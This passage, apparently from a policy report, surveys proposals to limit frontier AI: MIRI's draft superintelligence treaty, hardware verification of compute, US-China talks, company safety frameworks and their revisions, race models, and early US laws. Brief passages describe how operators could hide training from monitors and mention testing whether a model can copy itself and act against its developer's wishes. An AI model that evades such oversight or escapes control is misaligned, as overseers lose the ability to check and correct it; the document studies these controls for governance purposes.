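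The draft would require governments to control every developer, chip factory and researcher in their territory. The rules depend mainly on how much computation a training run uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Governments would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance notice to a new International Superintelligence Agency, including all the training code, and could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days. Smaller runs would have no oversight. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the ceiling is about a twentieth of what one company had used before the 2023 letter. Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP.

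Under the second trigger, which concerns chips, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site within 120 days. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, a realistic figure for training, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the main ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, so owners of smaller clusters could hardly break it by accident or in secret. But the same chips would reach the draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on further training in about six months, and the draft would leave them without continuous monitoring.

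The agency would check declared sites continuously, using inspectors, cameras, power readings and repeat runs of the work operators had declared. If it suspected a hidden site, a majority of the agency's 15-member Executive Council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to give access within 24 hours. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the Executive Council but no veto. But the country under inspection would have to approve the inspectors, and the agency could carry out at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country unless the Executive Council raised the limit. Governments would also watch each other with satellites and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

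The draft has unusually strong provisions for stopping development. The agency could pause a training run if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour. If it could not tell what a set of chips was being used for, the owner would have to switch them off.

A country that breached the treaty could face sanctions or lose hardware. As a last resort, individual governments could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. They could do so even against countries that never signed, because MIRI regards superintelligence anywhere as a threat to everyone. Yudkowsky had proposed air strikes in 2023, and the draft adds that strikes must be necessary and proportionate and that the council would review them afterwards. The draft justifies them by the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many lawyers reject the use of force against a threat that is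 not imminent. Striking a nuclear-armed country would also be extremely dangerous, whatever the treaty allowed, so the penalty is least credible against the countries most able to build superintelligence.

A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or destroy its large clusters, and it could still face Protective Actions after leaving.

The draft answers all five questions, which few containment proposals do, but it binds nobody because no government has signed it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's own governance researchers, proposes a similar agreement led by the United States and China and concedes that the political will for it does not exist.

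### Conditional treaties and the nuclear model

Other proposals would let development continue under supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and recommends a conditional treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. This treaty would allow large training runs if the audits go well, whereas MIRI's draft stops them by default and allows exceptions.

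That gives up fewer benefits and so may attract more governments, but it depends far more on the audits. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are still unreliable and cite the UK's institute, which says its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Researchers also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. One analyst in their review wants tests that could persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a bioweapon. Others would require the developer to show that the model is safe. Because the tests are immature, requiring proof of danger would rarely stop a model, while requiring proof of safety might allow very few.

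The reviewed proposals also differ on where regulation should start, with thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold difference. Some add a second threshold, above which only a single international laboratory could build models, and one of these adds a third, at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above which nobody could build them. The range suggests that researchers have no agreed way to relate computation to danger.

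Many proposals are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which accounts for declared nuclear material, inspects sites, installs cameras and takes environmental samples to detect hidden work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one plan that combines such an agency for AI with a "Secure Chips Agreement" based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Advanced chips would replace enriched uranium as the scarce ingredient that inspectors can count.

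Chips are scarce and physical, like uranium, and only a few companies make the best ones. But enrichment leaves traces that sampling can detect, while a chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same afterwards as one used to forecast the weather. Inspectors would have to know what the chips had computed as well as where they were. The military action in MIRI's draft and the remote off-switches in some other plans also go well beyond the nuclear precedent, because the IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

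### What inspectors could verify

Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. He based the ratings on published work, without testing the devices himself, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The table gives his ratings for the main tasks in verifying a treaty.

| Task | Tool | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Find large computing sites | Readings of electricity use | Usable now, for rough detection |
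| Visit a known or suspected site | Inspectors | Usable now |
| Locate individual chips | Timed signals between the chip and trusted servers | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Tell training from other work | Software that classifies patterns of power use and network traffic | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Count the operations a chip performs | A meter built into the chip | Needs research and development |
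| Confirm what a training run did | Stored snapshots that an inspector can replay | Needs research and development |
| Stop an unauthorised run from outside | A chip that fails without a renewed licence | Needs research and development |

A trusted server can estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

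Measuring how much a chip is used is harder. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and whoever controls the chip's built-in software can access them. A meter that resists tampering by the chip's owner would need protected hardware, and nobody has a working prototype. Developing one could take 18 months to four years, and it could take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have the hardware.

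Inspectors also need to distinguish training, which creates or changes a model, from other heavy computing, including the everyday use of models that a treaty would allow. Classifiers identified training correctly 95 per cent of the time across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. Developers can also split training across distant sites that rarely communicate, which leaves a much fainter pattern in the network traffic. In one such run, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

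Replay is a more direct check. During training, the developer regularly saves snapshots of the model's weights and a record of the data used. An inspector later picks a segment, runs it again from one snapshot and compares the result with the next snapshot. If the developer recorded the run honestly, the two should match within a small margin. This is hard to do for a huge run without excessive cost or exposing the model, and Ansari finds no protocol that is both efficient and provably secure.

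He concludes that the tools a treaty most needs are the least mature. He adds that the opportunity may pass, because the plan depends on only a few companies making the best chips and China is investing heavily to build its own. Inspectors do not have to wait for a perfect device, though. Ansari argues for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as IAEA seals do, because even a government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one without leaving traces. He sees a flaw secretly introduced at the factory as a more serious threat.

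MIRI's rule avoids much of this problem by requiring owners to switch off any chips the agency cannot verify. Inspectors can already confirm that a data centre is drawing no power. A strict halt is therefore easier to verify than a supervised industry, but it also stops any useful work the chips were doing.

### Compute and outcome as triggers

Regulators like to use compute as a measure because they can count it before a model exists, but the amount a given ability requires keeps falling. If better methods halved it every year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^24 within three and a half years, and MIRI's fixed ceiling would no longer prevent it. A developer can also train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train another model with compute below the threshold, a technique called distillation. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing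 model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. A limit on training also doesn't cover the computation a finished model uses to produce its answers.

A regulator can lower the threshold as methods improve, but each reduction covers more harmless work at universities and small companies. MIRI's draft would slow the improvement itself by restricting research that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to train or run. To enforce this, the agency could place auditors inside organisations and monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do such research. These measures would severely limit academic freedom, and ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

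A ban defined by outcome would prohibit only the dangerous system, but enforcing it would raise the same complications. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, and proof would come too late for enforcement. The draft therefore presumes that unauthorised training above its compute limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Turning the 2025 statement's prohibition into law would require a similar measurable substitute, which would reopen the dispute over where to set the threshold.

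### Objections to a halt

Many critics accept that advanced AI is dangerous but fear what enforcement would require. Whoever can decide which chips run, or switch them off remotely, has great power over other countries' economies and armies. At present that would mostly be the United States and a few allies. Ansari doubts that importing countries would accept this, and engineering cannot settle whether they would. Some designers suggest requiring several governments to approve any shutdown, but nobody has worked out in detail how this would work. Within a country, strict controls on compute could also protect the largest AI companies from new competitors, and an authoritarian government could use a chip registry against its opponents. A single international laboratory for the most powerful models would concentrate control even further.

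The lost benefits would depend on the design. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models where monitoring permits. The agency could also authorise larger training runs for medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety research, but only with a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, and patients who might benefit from a new medical model would have to wait for that vote. The delay is worth accepting for someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but hard to justify for someone who puts that risk at one in a thousand. No experiment has settled which estimate is closer to the truth.

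A unilateral halt is the weakest kind, because a country that stops alone remains exposed to whatever its rivals build and loses some influence over how they build it. Trying to hold rivals back as well can fail. Ansari cites a model suggesting that very strict export controls may push the other country to develop its own chips sooner. An agreement that covers both leading powers avoids most of these problems, provided each can detect cheating early enough to respond. Most serious proposals therefore depend on both Washington and Beijing.

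### The US-China dialogue

In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The dialogue is much less ambitious than a cap on development. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the governments agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, which the US named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump's preferred term. China said only that it respected the American wording. The Greek outlet InfoCom, in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or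 what information the two sides would share.

For an AI incident channel between the US and China to work, each government would first need a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. A government that relies on companies to volunteer information about incidents may have nothing to pass on.

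Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover best practices for testing advanced models. Xi called for the two countries to cooperate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, as Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xi and Joe Biden reached a similar understanding in 2024 that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. There is no published definition of a major operation and no way to check compliance.

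Neither the channel nor the military understanding limits how capable a system either country may build. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent remotely in overseas data centres. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

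## Company promises and how competition changed them, 2023 to early 2026

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These were the first major safety promises that leading AI companies made to a government. The White House (2023) recruited eight more companies that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The signatories promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated images and sound, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

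In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies made fairly concrete promises to protect unreleased model weights. They would limit access to staff whose jobs required it, run a program to detect insider threats, and store the weights in a secure environment.

Other terms were looser. The July promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any model then on the market, so a new model that equalled GPT-4 fell outside them. The September version covered models more powerful than the same company's previous best. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House wrote that new laws and enforcement would be necessary. It appointed nobody to check compliance and set no penalty for breaking the commitments.

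### Evidence of compliance

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only where its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

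The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

Protection of model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of the three available points each, and only Anthropic had described a program against insider threats. One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but the companies' individual scores average 17 per cent.

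A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and describing a defence in detail can help an attacker. Some signatories also developed few models of their own. The average score for labelling images and sound was high, at 92 per cent, partly because half the companies made no models that produce either and received the points automatically. The study therefore measures how much compliance an outsider could see, and it cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise.

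Wang and colleagues nevertheless think the companies could disclose more about security without weakening it, because at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points. They recommend that signatories to future commitments report after six months on what they have done to meet each commitment.

### How a frontier safety framework works

The White House commitments called for companies to test for dangerous abilities but didn't specify what to do if they found any. Frontier safety frameworks address that. Anthropic (2023) published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

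Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A chess program would be ASL-1. The company placed its own Claude 2 at ASL-2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to be much help to someone planning a catastrophe. ASL-3 was the next level up, and Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined until it came closer to building such a model. The policy then worked in four steps:

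1. **Capability threshold.** A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks. It also reached ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and keep going without human help.
2. **Test.** Anthropic would test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. Effective compute is the training computation adjusted for better methods. The company set its tests to give a warning early, with a margin equal to a sixfold increase. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could grow only fourfold before the next, so it should still be below the dangerous level when the warning came.
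3. **Required safeguard.** Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would secure its weights so that criminal groups were unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone used the model, leading experts would have to spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying, and failing, to obtain seriously harmful help.
4. **Decision.** If the safeguards were ready, training could continue. If they were not, Anthropic would pause and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. Where the danger was real, the pause would last until the safeguards existed. If a model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down its weights and senior staff would consider deleting them.

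Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and its *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state's reckless development threatened an imminent global catastrophe. In a footnote, Anthropic also rejected an excuse that later became important, namely that a danger in its own models was acceptable because other companies' models posed the same danger.

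The policy specified in detail what would trigger a duty, but Anthropic itself ran the tests, interpreted the results and decided whether to stop. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. The only penalty for a breach would be some damage to Anthropic's reputation.

OpenAI published a draft framework in December 2023. The version in force from April 2025, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI can develop a High model under suitable security but must add safeguards against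 misuse before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels" for separate dangers and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. In a February 2025 revision, the company recommended some safeguards to the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

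### Security levels for model weights

"Secure" can describe very different levels of protection. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND sought to make the term more precise. They examined 38 ways to steal a model and defined five security levels according to the attackers each should withstand.

| Level | Attackers that the security should usually defeat |
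|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, when the theft is a top priority |

The scale measures results, so a company cannot reach a level just by completing a checklist. Higher levels interfere more with ordinary work, because researchers who can't copy weights freely or connect new software to them run fewer experiments. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

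*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, estimates that the leading companies are at roughly SL3, which would leave their weights exposed to a determined state. The companies publish too little for an outsider to confirm this. The essay adds that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology.

### The biosafety precedent

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI safety levels on the US biosafety levels, which require stricter laboratories for more dangerous organisms. The biosafety levels were heavily influenced by an earlier dispute over recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources.

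In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked researchers worldwide to suspend certain experiments of this kind because they feared that altered bacteria might spread disease or antibiotic resistance. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to replace the moratorium with graded containment. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

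The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Institutions that received NIH money had to follow them, and a researcher who broke them could lose a grant. Compliance was voluntary for companies that paid for their own research. In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress introduced several bills to cover everyone, but none passed. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, and new evidence suggested that the experiments were safer than Berg's group had feared. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978.

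The NIH could enforce its guidelines because most of the researchers depended on its grants. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so no public funder has comparable power over them. Biologists also gave up less by stopping in 1974, when there was hardly a product to sell. Genentech, which built the modern biotechnology industry on recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976. The NIH later relaxed its guidelines, which supports one argument for flexible rules, since a statute written at the height of the alarm might have been slower to change.

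### The Seoul commitments and outside grades

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which extended Anthropic's approach to much of the industry. The developers came from North America, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would identify the point at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that point.

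This was nominally a pledge by much of the industry to stop if necessary, but each company chose its own thresholds. A company that chose a very high threshold could honour the pledge without changing anything. Some companies also missed the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and released it in August. By March 2026, 12 companies had such frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

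Outside groups have graded the companies, mostly harshly. For its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of independent experts to assess seven developers. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI came second with a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people. The same month SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated companies' risk management and gave none more than 35 per cent. The institute campaigns against developing superintelligence, and a different panel might have been more lenient. The rankings are harder to attribute to one group's opinions, because Anthropic and OpenAI also took the top two places in SaferAI's ratings and in the White House study.

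Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The dispute went no further because nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

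### Early revisions

Companies began revising their frameworks within about a year, often for good technical reasons. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its regular tests from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of quality. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin because it concluded that the science could not support so precise a number. If a 2023 law had required either figure, Anthropic could not have corrected it without a change in the law.

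A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is harder to judge. Its ASL-3 security standard had covered most insiders who might steal a model, excluding only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The company now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those whom a state had compromised. It argued that terrorists were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a public chatbot than by stealing its weights, and that very few employees could carry out such a theft anyway. That may be correct, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into use and had to meet it. Outsiders could not tell whether the change corrected a mistake or just made the standard easier to meet, because Anthropic both wrote the standard and certified that it had passed.

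The rules also began to account for rivals. Williams and Freund point out that the October 2024 version of Anthropic's rules broadened the emergency exception into what they call an "escape clause". If another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. If a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguard requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

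The argument behind the clause is about marginal risk, the additional danger that one more model creates. Suppose a rival has released a model that will help anyone make a nerve agent. A terrorist refused by OpenAI's model can use the rival's, so OpenAI's refusal prevents little harm, and OpenAI may lose legitimate chemists as customers. The reasoning is fairly strong for this kind of misuse but much weaker for a model that might act against its own developer's wishes, because another company's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's systems easier to control.

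Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked the clause, among other parts of the update. It appeared shortly after reports, noted by The Decoder, that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The conditions are meaningful, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The promise to remain more protective than the competitor also has a weakness. If every developer adopted it, then whenever the least careful company cut its safeguards, the others could cut theirs almost to the same level.

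### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

The main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* (as quoted by Futurism) that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently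 suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in an accompanying announcement. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Meanwhile, the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also said that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, citing RAND's conclusion about SL5 as an example.

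The old policy may also have discouraged honesty. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic believes that a developer whose model could help experts create new biological weapons would probably need security at about SL4. For its own models at that threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures, applied to more kinds of use. It also promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals and not "hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports cover some models that it uses only internally. Outside experts must review a report only if it concerns an extremely capable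 model and Anthropic has removed information needed to judge the risk.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead in building such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If all its relevant competitors can make that case for their own models, it will match their safeguards and delay until it has done so. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

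The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They credit Anthropic with keeping its existing safeguards and with publicly explaining why it goes ahead with risky models, which no other frontier company does in a structured way. Their main defence of the change is that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have honoured the pledge and fallen behind its competitors, or kept the pledge and used the escape clause to avoid pausing. They would rather a company admit that it will not pause than make a promise it will not keep.

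They still have several objections. A pause would have been costly, and therefore a convincing signal that the danger was serious. A report that admits high risk but justifies continuing would attract far less attention. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. And if it believes that only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

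Honesty is a good reason to prefer version 3.0 to a false promise, but it also shows how weak voluntary safeguards can be. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the pledge before ever having to choose between pausing and keeping up. By 26 May 2026 the company had listed three further versions of the policy.

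Anthropic and OpenAI kept their voluntary policies and wrote separate documents to show how they comply with laws such as California's SB 53, which the next section covers.

### Why one company has trouble waiting

An invented example shows how competition can undo a sincere promise. Two companies are about to finish equally powerful models. Each can wait until its safeguards are ready or release its model before they are. The table gives either company's profit, in arbitrary units.

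| | The other company waits | The other company rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This company waits | 8 | 2 |
| This company rushes | 10 | 4 |
| Gain from rushing | 2 | 2 |

If the other company waits, rushing earns 10 instead of 8, because the first product on the market wins most of the customers. If the other company rushes, rushing too earns 4 instead of 2. Rushing therefore earns 2 more whatever the other company does, so both rush and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 8 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

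Now suppose that a regulator penalises rushing. An expected penalty of 3 would reduce the payoffs from rushing to 7 and 1, which are worse than the 8 and 2 from waiting. Any expected penalty above 2 has this effect. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so if inspectors catch only a quarter of the companies that rush, the fine has to be greater than 8:

0.25 × fine > 2, so fine > 8

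That is more than a company earns when both wait. Better inspection can substitute for a larger fine. If inspectors caught half the offenders, a fine just above 4 would be enough. If they caught one in twenty, the fine would have to exceed 40, and a company that could not pay that much might not be deterred.

The rule also leaves both companies better off, with 8 each instead of 4, so a company can drop its own pledge and ask the government to impose the same restriction on everyone without contradicting itself. If the rule does not cover a foreign competitor, though, the company that waits gets 2 and the one that rushes gets 10.

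A voluntary promise changes the result only if breaking it would reduce the company's payoff by more than 2, through lost customers, staff or public trust. Conditional promises can also help. If each company can see what the other is doing and respond at once, a company that rushes no longer gets 10, because the other rushes too and both get 4, so waiting for 8 is the better choice. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles this arrangement, but it is difficult to carry out because companies cannot easily see each other's safeguards.

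The payoffs include only the companies' profits and leave out the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone, including the company that causes it. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a model that includes this risk. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability score and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

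A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If there is none, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's victory. Suppose that two teams know each other's scores and the leader is ahead by *d*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the other team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, and that is also roughly what winning would be worth to it, given the risk of disaster. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It will stay behind as long as:

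*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d* / *e*

The leader can therefore be safer and still win if its lead is larger or the enmity is lower. With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, its safety level can be only 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can be completely safe and still win. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay while it has a significant lead follows much the same logic.

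Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that additional teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Better information about capabilities can also raise the risk, since teams that know they are nearly level have more reason to cut corners. This complicates the case for transparency, because publishing how advanced a model is could intensify a race, while publishing how well a company protects it could help rivals trust each other enough to wait.

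In the model, there is one prize and safety always slows development. Real companies sell to many customers over many years, and some safeguards are cheap or make a product more attractive. Anthropic said it had introduced its ASL-3 protections at a reasonable cost, and it kept them as a firm commitment in version 3.0. It changed the stronger security, which it expected to be much more expensive, into a recommendation to the industry.

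## What the first laws require, 2023 to 2026

### The 2023 reporting order

The first US government rule for frontier models only required companies to report. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president some control over private industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protection of the weights and the results of its red-team tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

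A company could have reported that its model had failed every test and released it the next day without breaking the order. Officials would still have learned from the reports who was training the largest models, which outsiders otherwise learn only when a company chooses to announce it.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but never adopted it. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months. A president can rescind a predecessor's order without the legislative vote needed to repeal a statute. By then, the effort to write statutes had moved to the European Union and the US states.

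### What SB 1047 would have required

California nearly enacted a much stricter law. Its legislature passed a bill by Senator Scott Wiener in late August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would also have counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

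The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, including by highly skilled and well-funded attackers. It had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and put senior staff in charge of following it. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping training and switching off every copy under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. When shutting down a model, the developer had to consider whether a sudden stop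 would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power company that might depend on the model by then.

The protocol had to describe when the developer would shut the model down, but the bill let the developer choose those conditions. A separate, stricter provision barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that used such a model to work on its own software would have broken the law even if it never sold the model.

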